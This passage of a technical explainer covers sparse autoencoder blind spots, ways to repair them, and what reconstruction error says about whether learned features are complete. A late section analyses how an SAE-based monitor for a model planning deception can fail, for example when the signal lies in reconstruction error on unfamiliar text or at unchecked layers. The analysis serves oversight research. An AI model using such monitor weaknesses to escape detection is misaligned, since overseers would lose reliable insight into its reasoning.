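To find out whether the text or the model mattered more, the researchers trained two more SAEs on the base version of the model. The one trained on conversations was better at reconstructing the chat model's refusal direction than the SAE trained on the chat model with the Pile. Galichin and colleagues later also found that the text mattered more, accounting for most of the increase in FVU on chat data. The refusal experiment used one small model and one SAE per condition, so it doesn't show how much the results vary between training runs.

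O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) made a similar comparison for medicine in *Resurrecting the Salmon*. They trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using about 195,000 medical questions with their answers, and compared them with *Gemma Scope* SAEs of matching size. At every sparsity tested, the medical SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more of the variance. A linear function of the activation also predicted less of their error, as one would expect if training had added latents for missing medical features.

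This supports the idea that the data caused the gap, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. About 94% of the examples came from one collection of entrance exam questions, and O'Neill and colleagues put every example into a uniform format, so some of the gain may come from learning what exam questions look like. Training used 49 million of the dataset's roughly 50 million tokens, which leaves little unseen text for testing. The largest dictionary had about a million latents, or one for every 47 training tokens, so it could have fitted details of particular questions.

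### Continuing to train an existing SAE

Starting from a general SAE saves compute, and mixing the missed text with general text should keep the SAE usable on other text. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes an early use of such a mixture. Few of the 34 million latents in the company's largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet were specific to biological weapons. The most relevant ones concerned dangerous or illegal items in general, such as bombs and drugs. After researchers added synthetic text about biological weapons to the training mixture, the SAE learned latents for more specific topics, such as modifying pathogens. The note gives no reconstruction scores, so it is evidence about which latents an SAE learns, but not about how much the error fell.

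A blind-spot batch is usually much too small to train on, but a small sample can be used to find more text like it. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) used 9,200 tokens of physics papers to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of related text from OpenWebText, which the general SAE had been trained on. They then trained this SAE further on the retrieved text. It had 16,384 latents and reconstructed activations from a layer of Gemma 2B. As a control, they trained another copy on all of OpenWebText.

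The copies trained on retrieved text did better on physics at the same L0, as measured by the language model's perplexity (the exponential of its prediction loss) with the SAE spliced in. Retrieving text by similarity of meaning and then ranking it by its estimated influence on the SAE's loss worked best, and retrieval by meaning alone was almost as good. Retrieval by matching words did reasonably well on physics papers but much worse on a separate set of physics questions and instructions. All the retrieved text came from the general SAE's training collection, so that SAE's training data already included relevant material, but it was too rare for the SAE to learn latents for it.

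Muhamed and colleagues also changed the loss so that rare failures count for more. For $N$ tokens with losses $L_i$, the tilted loss is

$$\tilde{L} = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_i}\right)$$

When $t$ is close to zero, the tilted loss is close to the ordinary average. As $t$ grows, it approaches the largest loss. For example, four tokens with losses of 1, 1, 1 and 9 have an average loss of 3 and a tilted loss of 7.6 at $t = 1$. The worst token then has 99.9% of the weight in a training step, compared with 25% under the average. SAEs trained with the tilted loss were better at detecting rare concepts and had similar perplexity. The tilted loss directly counters the tendency to neglect rare inputs, but it weights tokens only by their loss, so it also emphasizes isolated oddities that belong to no slice.

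Continued training can also lower the error without adding features. *Domain Specific SAEs*, a 2024 comparison on Gemma 2B, continued training a general SAE on textbooks in subjects such as biology and mathematics, using 1 to 10 million tokens per subject. The language model's predictions improved, but the latents hardly changed direction, and the texts that activated them most strongly stayed the same. The SAE seems to have adjusted all its latents slightly to suit the subject.

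Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tried both continuing to train an existing SAE and training a new one from scratch for Gemma 2 9B, using conversations that included the chat model's own replies. Both methods improved latent-based classifiers for harmful requests by about the same amount, but closed only about half the gap to a linear classifier that used the original activations. Adding the task's own prompts to the training data made no significant difference. Missing data therefore explains at most part of the SAE's failure on this task. The rest could come from the SAE's design, or harmful intent may not be a single feature in the model.

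### Training a second SAE on the errors

A third option leaves the original SAE unchanged and trains a small additional one to predict its errors. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, call this method SAE Boost. With $e = x - \hat{x}$ for the original SAE's error, the additional SAE, or error SAE, computes

$$\hat{e} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\text{res}}\;\sigma\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\text{res}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}^{\text{res}}\right)$$

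Its input is the full activation $x$, and only its target is the error. Training on text from the missed domain minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,S$$

where $S$ is the usual sparsity penalty. The final reconstruction is $\hat{x} + \hat{e}$. Since $e - \hat{e} = x - (\hat{x} + \hat{e})$, the error SAE is trained to reduce exactly the error that remains after its output is added. Its decoder has no offset, so it adds nothing when none of its latents are active. This should keep it from changing reconstructions of ordinary text.

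Koriagin and colleagues tested the method on layer 24 of two models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For Qwen they used an SAE they had trained on educational web pages, and for Llama they used one from *Llama Scope*. Each error SAE had 1,024 latents, with about 5 active per token, and was trained on a billion tokens from its domain. The figures below are calculated from the variance explained and the prediction losses in the paper.

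| Model | Text | FVU, original SAE | FVU, with error SAE | Fall in delta loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Chemistry | 0.429 | 0.284 | 0.17 |
| Qwen | Russian | 0.545 | 0.275 | 2.66 |
| Qwen | UN debates | 0.307 | 0.226 | 0.19 |
| Llama | Chemistry | 0.449 | 0.298 | 0.21 |
| Llama | Russian | 0.343 | 0.287 | 0.13 |
| Llama | UN debates | 0.332 | 0.244 | 0.11 |

On general web text, the original SAEs had an FVU of 0.281 for Qwen and 0.328 for Llama. Russian was therefore a serious blind spot for the Qwen SAE but hardly one for the Llama SAE, and both reconstructed UN debates about as well as general text. For Qwen, the error SAEs lowered the FVU on chemistry and Russian to about the level of general text.

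The same held for other languages. Before the repair, the Qwen SAE's FVU ranged from 0.432 on Dutch to 0.652 on Japanese, with German, Italian, Portuguese and Polish in between. Afterwards, it was 0.305 on Japanese and between 0.252 and 0.267 on the others. These figures measure reconstruction directly, so they are better evidence of a language blind spot than *Gemma Scope*'s high delta loss on parliamentary speeches, but they still lack a control matched for subject.

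After long training, adding any one of the error SAEs changed the variance explained and the prediction loss on general text by less than 1%. An error SAE trained on fewer than 100 million tokens could reduce the variance explained on general text by up to 31%, and this interference became negligible only after about 200 million tokens.

### How the alternatives compare

Koriagin and colleagues gave several other methods the same billion tokens. One added 1,024 latents to the original dictionary and trained only those. Another, called stitching, retrained a copy of the whole SAE and moved the 1,024 latents that had changed most into the original. Full fine-tuning continued training every latent on the new domain alone. These are the results for Russian, again for Qwen:

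| Method | FVU, Russian | L0, Russian | FVU, general text | L0, general text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.545 | 57 | 0.281 | 50 |
| Error SAE | 0.275 | 62 | 0.281 | 50 |
| Added latents | 0.259 | 71 | 0.292 | 52 |
| Stitching | 0.495 | 60 | 0.298 | 50 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.171 | 50 | 0.483 | 66 |

Of these methods, full fine-tuning comes closest to testing why the SAE reconstructs some inputs poorly, because it keeps the dictionary the same size. It cut the SAE's error on Russian by more than two-thirds with slightly fewer active latents than before, so the design can reconstruct Russian activations well. But the error on general text rose sharply, as it did after fine-tuning on chemistry or UN debates. This test alone therefore can't show whether one dictionary of that size could handle both kinds of text.

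The small number of added latents suggests that an SAE doesn't need a much bigger dictionary to cover both general text and a specialized domain. For Llama, an error SAE with 1,024 latents, about 3% of the original SAE's 32,768, brought the FVU on chemistry below that on general text. Koriagin and colleagues also fine-tuned SAEs on various mixtures of general text and UN debates, and none gave as good a combination of scores as the error SAE. Training on a balanced mixture from the start might still do better.

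The paper concludes that the error SAE offers the best balance, which is fair for general text. On the missed domains, simply adding latents was slightly more accurate for Russian and chemistry and equally accurate for UN debates, but it used more active latents each time, which may explain much of its advantage. On UN debates, letting the error SAE use 10 latents instead of 5 reduced its FVU from 0.226 to 0.219.

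Several error SAEs can be used together. When those for chemistry, Russian and UN debates were all added, the variance explained on each domain was lower by about one percentage point or less than with the matching one alone. The combination could work less well on text that belongs to two domains, because each error SAE learns to predict the whole of $e$. If two of them did so perfectly on a Russian chemistry paper, their sum would be $2e$ and the remaining error would be as large as before.

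### Better reconstruction with misleading latents

An error SAE can correct the reconstruction without correctly explaining the input. Suppose a chemistry feature points along $(0, 1)$ and has a strength of 5. The original SAE has no latent for chemistry, so it activates its recipe latent, which points along $(0.6, 0.8)$, with a strength of 4. The reconstruction is $(2.4, 3.2)$ and the error is $(-2.4, 1.8)$. The error SAE therefore learns a latent along $(-0.8, 0.6)$ with a strength of 3. The two outputs add up to exactly $(0, 5)$, although neither latent points along the chemistry feature.

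The error is now zero, but the recipe latent still activates on chemistry papers, and the new latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.6 with the real chemistry direction. An analyst who interpreted the two latents separately would misunderstand both.

Training on errors tends to produce latents that are dissimilar to the original ones, whether or not they match the model's features. In the example, the new latent is perpendicular to the recipe latent, while the true chemistry direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the recipe latent. This affects how to interpret a result from Koriagin and colleagues, who found that the error SAE's latents were less similar to the original ones than latents from other methods were. They took this as a sign that the error SAE's latents capture new information.

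Human ratings are better evidence. In *Domain Specific SAEs*, two people rated how specific each latent was to mathematics or biology, without knowing which SAE it came from. Latents from the error SAE scored higher on average than those from a new SAE trained directly on the same textbooks, although the new SAE preserved the model's predictions slightly better.

### More data and a common dictionary

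Most of the improvement in average reconstruction comes early in training. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained four kinds of SAE on three language models with 5, 25 or 50 million tokens of web text and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million. For one BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, loss recovered was 0.979 with 5 million tokens, 0.985 with 25 or 50 million, and 0.987 with 500 million.

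Such differences look small when measured by loss recovered. The SAE left 2.1% of the loss unrecovered with the smallest amount of data, about 60% more than the 1.3% it left with the largest. With 25 million tokens, it left only about 15% more than with the largest amount. These scores are all averages over general text, so reconstruction of rare inputs could have kept improving after the average had nearly levelled off.

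The latents took much longer to stabilize. Ghosh and colleagues paired each latent with one in the SAE trained on 500 million tokens, and counted a match if the encoder and decoder directions both selected the same partner with a cosine similarity above 0.7. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of latents matched after 5 million tokens, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. Retraining on a small amount of text may therefore fix the reconstruction error but produce latents that would change with more training.

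Selecting unusual activations for training did not improve average reconstruction either. When Ghosh and colleagues chose 5 million tokens whose activations lay far apart, instead of at random, loss recovered for the same kind of SAE fell from 0.979 to 0.951. Part of the fall probably came from a lower L0 on the test text (51 instead of 80). The selection also favoured long activation vectors, which averaged 29% above normal length. Choosing text by its subject or language avoids this bias.

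Separate SAEs for separate domains also lack a common dictionary. An analyst who wants to know whether the same feature is active in a medical note and a legal contract would have to match latents between two SAEs. Few would probably match, since few latents matched between SAEs trained on different amounts of the same web text. Error SAEs and added latents avoid much of this problem because they leave the original latents in place, and the analyst can still compare those across domains.

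### Reusing a batch as training data

Once an SAE has trained on a blind-spot batch, the batch is no longer a valid test of whether the retraining worked. The SAE may have overfit to the documents in it, so a lower error on them is weak evidence that it reconstructs similar text better.

Testing on held-out documents from the same source may not be enough. When Muhamed and colleagues trained repeatedly on their small sample of physics papers, the results improved on other papers from the same collection but got worse on the physics questions and instructions, a decline that testing on held-out papers alone would not have shown. The SAE had apparently adapted to the form of the papers more than to physics.

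The analyst should therefore split the batch by document before training and collect a second test set from a different source. For French, the training text might be web pages and the second test set transcribed speech. If a retrieval system gathers more training text, the analyst has to remove any copies of the test documents. The evaluation should also include general text and other slices, since full fine-tuning on Russian greatly increased the error elsewhere.

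If the first repair fails and the analyst uses the test results to choose new training text, those results influence the next SAE. The next round then needs test documents that the analyst did not use to make that choice.

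## What a blind spot says about whether the learned features are complete

A team that has repaired several blind spots may want to call its SAE complete. This could mean that the SAE reconstructs activations accurately, that it has a latent for every concept of interest, or that its latents capture everything the network uses. A blind spot can be evidence against any of these claims, but high reconstruction error alone refutes only the first.

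### Three meanings of completeness

| Claim | Meaning | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate reconstruction | The SAE reconstructs activations well on a stated kind of text | High error on text of that kind |
| Concept coverage | Every concept on a stated list has a latent | A listed concept that no latent detects |
| Full capture | The active latents represent everything the network uses on an input | Something the network uses that the latents leave out |

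Whether a blind-spot batch refutes a claim of accurate reconstruction depends on how the claim is worded. In the earlier example, 1% of tokens have an FVU of 0.60 and the rest have 0.10. This refutes the claim that "the SAE reconstructs every kind of web text well", but not the claim that "the average FVU on web text is below 0.11", because the average is 0.105.

The batch must also consist of text that the claim covers. High error on French doesn't contradict a claim about English web pages. A claim that doesn't specify a kind of text is hard to defend, because a dictionary that suits one kind may not suit another. For example, the GPT-2 SAEs in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* met the conditions for an optimal dictionary on web text but not on computer code.

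High reconstruction error doesn't by itself show that a sparse autoencoder lacks a latent for a concept, because the error can have other causes. To test whether it has one, the analyst has to label which inputs contain the concept and look for a latent that is active on those inputs and inactive on others.

The strongest claim is that the SAE's features capture everything the network relies on. A blind spot is evidence against this if replacing the activations with their reconstructions changes the model's predictions more than comparable errors of the same size would, because the SAE has then probably lost something the network relies on. Even if the predictions hardly change, the claim may be false, because a missing feature, such as one for refusal, may affect predictions on only a few tokens.

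Some of what a network uses may not be represented by any direction in its activations. For example, a network could follow a rule of French grammar through the combined effect of many weights, with no direction for the rule. No dictionary could then contain a latent for the rule, however accurately it reconstructed the activations.

### Why one failure outweighs many passes

One confirmed exception disproves the claim that an SAE reconstructs every kind of text in a collection well, no matter how many other batches have low error. Even with no known exceptions, a hundred low-error batches don't prove the claim, because nobody has a full list of the kinds of text in a large collection.

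This asymmetry applies only to confirmed failures. If the high error was due to chance, larger activation norms or a different rule for excluding tokens, the batch is not evidence that the learned features are incomplete.

After finding a blind spot for legal contracts, a team can reasonably claim that the autoencoder reconstructs everything else well. That may be true, but the batches that passed earlier support this claim no better than they supported the original one, which turned out to be false.

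Passed batches are still evidence, and the more likely they were to reveal a failure, the stronger that evidence is. If an SAE does well on twenty languages that were rare in its training text, it will probably do well on another rare language. Good results on twenty batches of English news would be almost no evidence about that language.

### What a random sample shows

A random sample can support a claim about how often the SAE fails. The analyst chooses a threshold in advance, such as an FVU of 0.40 for a whole document, and counts every document above it as a failure. If a fraction $p$ of the collection are failures, the probability that $n$ randomly chosen documents include none is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives an upper bound:

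$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05$, which is 2.996. With no failures in 3,000 documents, the failure rate is therefore at most about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 samples of this size would contain no failures.

A rate of 0.1% would still mean a million failures in a billion documents. The analyst would need three million documents without a failure to lower the bound to one in a million. One failure among 3,000 documents raises the bound to about 0.16%, and two raise it to 0.21%.

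Random samples are especially poor at finding rare blind spots. Suppose one document in 10,000 is a legal contract, and the SAE fails on all of them. The analyst would probably miss the problem with a sample of 3,000 documents, which has a 74% chance of containing no contracts, whereas a billion documents would include about 100,000.

A hand-picked batch is much better at finding such failures, but it gives no overall failure rate, because the analyst decided how many contracts to put in it. If the slices don't overlap and together make up the whole collection, the overall rate is

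$$p = \sum_s q_s\,p_s$$

where $q_s$ is slice $s$'s share of the collection and $p_s$ is the failure rate within it. A batch from one slice can only provide that slice's $p_s$, and only if the analyst drew its documents at random from the slice.

A failed batch, together with the slice's share of the collection, gives a useful minimum for the overall failure rate. Suppose French makes up 2% of a collection. If the SAE fails on 40% of the French documents, it fails on at least 0.8% of the whole collection. If 3,000 random French documents all pass, the failure rate for French is at most 0.1%, but the SAE could still fail on any share of the other 98%, so a passed batch gives practically no maximum for the overall rate.

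The bound of $3/n$ holds only if the documents are sampled independently from the collection the claim is about. It doesn't apply if the text changes after the test or if users search for inputs on which the SAE fails.

### Low error with the wrong latents

Even low error on every document wouldn't show that the latents match the network's features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested SAEs on artificial data that should have been easy. Each activation had 100 entries and was a sum of about 20 random feature directions. The SAEs had exactly 3,200 latents, one for each feature, and a target L0 of 20, so their size and sparsity were correct. One SAE still recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, but the TopK design recovered 99.9%. The paper suggests that TopK's strict limit on active latents leaves less room for alternative solutions.

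In a more realistic version of the test, the most common features occurred in about one in 16 activations and the rarest in one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7% to 9%.

Most of the recovered features were among the most frequent, which helps explain the high scores. With the frequency distribution used in the test, the most common 8% of features account for more than half of all occurrences. An SAE that learned only those features could reconstruct much of a typical activation while missing the other 92%. A batch in which one of the rare features appeared often might reveal that the SAE had not learned it.

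The paper's experiments on Gemma 2 2B support the same conclusion, but less strongly. In one variant, every decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. At an L0 of 160, this JumpReLU SAE explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for a fully trained one. The restricted SAEs also did as well as fully trained ones in a test of editing facts, such as changing the country a city is in without changing its language.

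However, a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that starting point, so these latents may have learned something real. When the directions couldn't move at all, the variance explained fell to 58%. The paper presents its results as a criticism of the standard tests, not as a verdict on SAEs.

Even perfect training would leave some ambiguity. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, if two features always occur together, no method that relies only on reconstruction can reliably separate them. Suppose one feature points along $(1,0)$, another along $(0,1)$, and both are always present with strength 1. The activation is then always $(1,1)$, and a single latent in that direction reconstructs it exactly.

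A blind-spot batch can help here if the analyst finds inputs with only the first feature. Their activation is $(1,0)$, and the closest point the latent can produce is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which leaves half of the squared length unexplained. The high error shows that the latent mixes two features, but the analyst first has to think of inputs that separate them.

Features that occur separately can still be ambiguous when their directions are too similar, because different sparse sums may then produce nearly the same activation. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that researchers don't yet understand well whether real SAE dictionaries avoid this problem.

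### A concept without its own latent

An SAE may also partly represent a concept that was absent from its training data. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, trained SAEs on a vision model's representations of photographs from ten classes. They then trained new SAEs without one of the classes, the tench (a fish). For each SAE, they looked for a latent, or a set of latents active together, that was active on tench photographs and not on others. They scored the match by F1, which combines precision (the share of selected photographs that show a tench) with recall (the share of tench photographs selected).

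| SAE design | F1 with tench in the training data | F1 without tench |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| ReLU | 0.87 | 0.74 |

With tench in the training data, a single TopK latent reached 0.98. When tench was left out, latents learned from the other nine classes still identified many of the tench photographs. For the ReLU SAE (the early design with an L1 penalty), precision was 0.94 and recall was 0.61, so most of the photographs the chosen latents selected were tench, but they missed 39% of the tench photographs.

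F1 depends on which latents are active and doesn't measure reconstruction error. But the result suggests how an SAE could reconstruct a new concept fairly well without a latent for it. If latents for hands, grass and wet surfaces account for most of a tench photograph, the remaining error may be small. Low error on such photographs would then be weak evidence that the dictionary contains a tench latent.

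The tench is also an unusually easy case. A linear classifier identifies it more accurately than it does any other class in the test, so combinations of latents may do worse on subtler concepts. Zhang and colleagues also needed labelled tench photographs to choose the right latents, and an analyst looking for an unsuspected concept has no such labels.

### Testing coverage against a list

Researchers can measure concept coverage directly if they have a list of concepts. In an early large test at Anthropic, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024) gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short text naming a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five most active latents on the last token. Claude described what each latent responded to, and a person judged whether any description specifically identified the concept.

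When asked, Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough and dozens of streets in many of them. Yet the largest SAE, with 34 million latents, had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. It explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, but that figure can't be used to identify which boroughs lack latents.

Templeton and colleagues then tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. The more often a concept appeared in the training text, the more likely it was to have a latent. For all three sizes of SAE, the chance of having a latent reached 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of latents in use. The largest SAE had about 12 million latents in use, so its threshold was just under one occurrence in 12 million tokens. By this rule, an SAE would need about a billion latents in use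 to have a 50% chance of including one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

The training text for these SAEs was very similar to Claude's, so the test can't show whether a concept needs to be common in the SAE's training text or in the model's. If the model represents a rare concept only weakly, adding more text about that concept to the SAE's training data may not help much.

Larger dictionaries also don't use all their extra latents for new concepts. A single latent for San Francisco in the smallest SAE corresponded to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. In other cases a larger SAE learned something new, such as a group of earthquake latents with no counterpart in the smallest. The number of latents is therefore a poor measure of how many concepts a dictionary covers.

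The 60% figure depends on how the test was set up. A borough's latent might have ranked sixth, or its description might have been too vague for the judge to accept. A latent that passed might be inactive on many other mentions of the same borough. Even if a latent is missing, the reconstruction may still contain the information. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City.

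In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used many labelled images instead of one prompt per concept. They trained SAEs on two vision models' representations of bird photographs, which were labelled for 312 attributes such as a cone-shaped bill or brown upper parts. For each attribute, they chose up to three latents and predicted that the attribute was present if any of them was active.

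Larger dictionaries produce more accidental matches, so the score of an untrained SAE was subtracted. A dictionary of 4,096 latents contains about 11.4 billion sets of three, and some of these will fit almost any list of labels by chance.

All the SAE designs scored well below linear classifiers trained on the original representations, so the representations contained information about the attributes that the latents only partly recovered. For example, very few birds in the dataset have purple underparts, and none of the four photographs that most strongly activated the chosen latents showed them. Klotz and colleagues explain this failure by the attribute's rarity, which agrees with the result for Claude.

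A further check of the matches used 2,933 pairs of bird pictures that differed in one attribute, such as a solid or a spotted breast. For TopK SAEs trained on one of the two vision models, larger dictionaries matched the labels better, up to 2,048 latents, but their latents responded less reliably when the attribute changed. Some of the better matches therefore came from correlations, such as an attribute that often appears with a certain background. A coverage test that uses only labelled examples would count these as successes.

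Both kinds of test check only the concepts on the list. A dictionary that covers all of them may still lack latents for properties nobody thought to label.

### Inferring that a concept is absent

Completeness matters most when a safety argument relies on a latent being inactive. For example, a monitor might check a model for signs that it is planning to deceive a user. For a concept $X$, the argument is that no latent for $X$ is active, so the network is not representing $X$. This argument depends on four premises.

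1. If the network represents $X$ on this input, it does so at the layer the SAE reads, in a form that a sum of directions can express.
2. The dictionary has a latent for $X$.
3. The analyst has found this latent and knows what it responds to.
4. The latent is active whenever $X$ is present, including on this kind of input.

The conclusion follows if all four are true, but each can be false, and a low average error doesn't establish any of them.

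The network might represent $X$ only at a later layer, or only at a token the monitor doesn't check. The dictionary might lack a latent for $X$ because $X$ is rare in ordinary text, as was the case with biological weapons in Anthropic's largest SAE.

Identifying the right latent is also hard. Describing a latent too broadly is the dangerous mistake for this inference. If a supposed "deception" latent responds only to lies in fiction, its inactivity gives no evidence about whether a business email is deceptive. Describing a latent too narrowly does less harm. If the analyst thinks a latent responds only to deception but it responds to all dishonest behaviour, its inactivity is still evidence that there is no deception.

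A correctly described latent may still have gaps. For example, the latent for words starting with S isn't active on "short". Zhang and colleagues measured such gaps for latents that detect a word's first letter in Gemma 2 2B. In TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents and an L0 of 20 to 40, the gaps affected 22% to 32% of the tokens that a linear classifier assigned to the correct letter. With an L0 of 160 or more, they affected at most 2.4%.

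In a TopK SAE, a latent with a positive score can still be inactive because other latents scored higher. At an L0 of 20, the general letter latents had positive scores on 85% to 96% of the tokens where only a more specific latent was active, compared with 2% to 12% for randomly chosen latents. A monitor could therefore also check a latent's score before the SAE discards all but the largest scores. The result of this check would be less clear at a higher L0, where the missing latent typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands.

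A blind spot makes the inference much weaker on the inputs it covers. The active latents describe only the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, while the network uses the whole activation $x = \hat{x} + e$. Suppose a linear classifier detects $X$ by measuring the activation along a direction $v$. Then

$$v \cdot x = v \cdot \hat{x} + v \cdot e$$

On a French prompt, the three terms might be 5, 0.5 and 4.5. The activation has a large component in the direction of $X$, but no latent for $X$ is active, and nearly all of the component is in the error, which the monitor does not use.

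Another invented example shows how much evidence the monitor loses. Suppose $X$ is present in 10% of the prompts under review. On general text, its latent is active on 95% of the prompts that contain $X$ and on 1% of those that don't. If the latent is inactive, the probability that $X$ is present falls to

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.05}{0.10 \times 0.05 + 0.90 \times 0.99} \approx 0.6\%$$

Suppose the latent is active on only 40% of the French prompts that contain $X$. By the same calculation, an inactive latent then lowers the initial estimate only from 10% to 6.3%. An analyst who used the general figure would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 11.

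High error on a blind spot doesn't prove that the SAE is losing $X$, since it may be losing something unrelated, and low error doesn't prove that it captures $X$. If $X$ accounts for 1 unit of a total variance of 100, missing it completely raises the FVU by only 0.01. This is why SAEs with fairly similar scores on conversations could differ so much in how well they represented the refusal direction. When one direction dominates the variance, even larger losses can have little effect on the FVU.

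Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly, and a monitor that relies on inactive latents is an example. For a known concept with labelled examples, it seems better to apply a linear classifier to the original activations, at least as a second check. Smith and colleagues found that such a classifier detected harmful requests better than one based on latents. The linear classifier could also fail on unfamiliar text, so it needs testing on the same batches.

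### What an incomplete dictionary is good for

An SAE doesn't have to be complete to be useful. *Position* (2025) argues that SAEs may be less effective than other methods for acting on known concepts but are powerful tools for discovering unknown ones. Detecting harmful requests starts from a known concept, while an auditor looking for the factors that bias a model's decisions about job applications doesn't know them in advance. The paper suggests similar uses in health research, such as finding new patient characteristics that predict health outcomes.

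Discovery is less sensitive to missing latents because a single latent can be enough for a finding. Suppose the auditor finds that a latent for gaps in employment is unusually active on rejected applications. The SAE may lack latents for other biases, but that doesn't make this finding false.

The auditor still has to confirm the finding without relying on the SAE, for example by writing pairs of applications that differ only in whether there is a gap and comparing the model's decisions. This is necessary because a latent's name can be misleading. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to naming latents after the examples that activate them most strongly, because most of the text that activates the "Golden Gate Bridge" latent has nothing to do with the bridge. Even the near-random SAEs had latents with plausible descriptions.

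The defence applies only to what the auditor finds. If the search finds no latent for applicants' ethnicity, the auditor can't conclude that ethnicity has no effect on the decisions. Because SAEs tend to learn common features first, the search will also be more likely to find biases that affect many applications than rarer ones that may be just as serious.

### Wording a completeness claim

A defensible claim names the text, the failure threshold and the list of concepts, and it reports the failures that the team found. Here is an example with invented figures:

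> On English web pages collected in 2025, this SAE has an average FVU of 0.10 at an L0 of 50, excluding start-of-text tokens. None of 3,000 randomly chosen pages had an FVU above 0.40, so at most about 0.1% of such pages exceed that level, with 95% confidence. In tests on 24 other kinds of text, the FVU was above 0.40 for Python code, legal contracts and French. For 310 of 500 listed concepts, at least one latent reached an F1 of 0.8 on new examples. The tests did not cover concepts outside this list. The model may represent a concept even when the latent for it is inactive.

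The example doesn't include a claim of full capture, which no finite set of tests could establish. The team should fix the threshold and the list of concepts before the tests, because choosing them afterwards can make almost any SAE look good. Publishing the batches would let other researchers repeat the measurements and add kinds of text that the team didn't consider. If the team retrains the SAE or applies it to a new version of the model, it needs to rerun the tests before repeating the claim.
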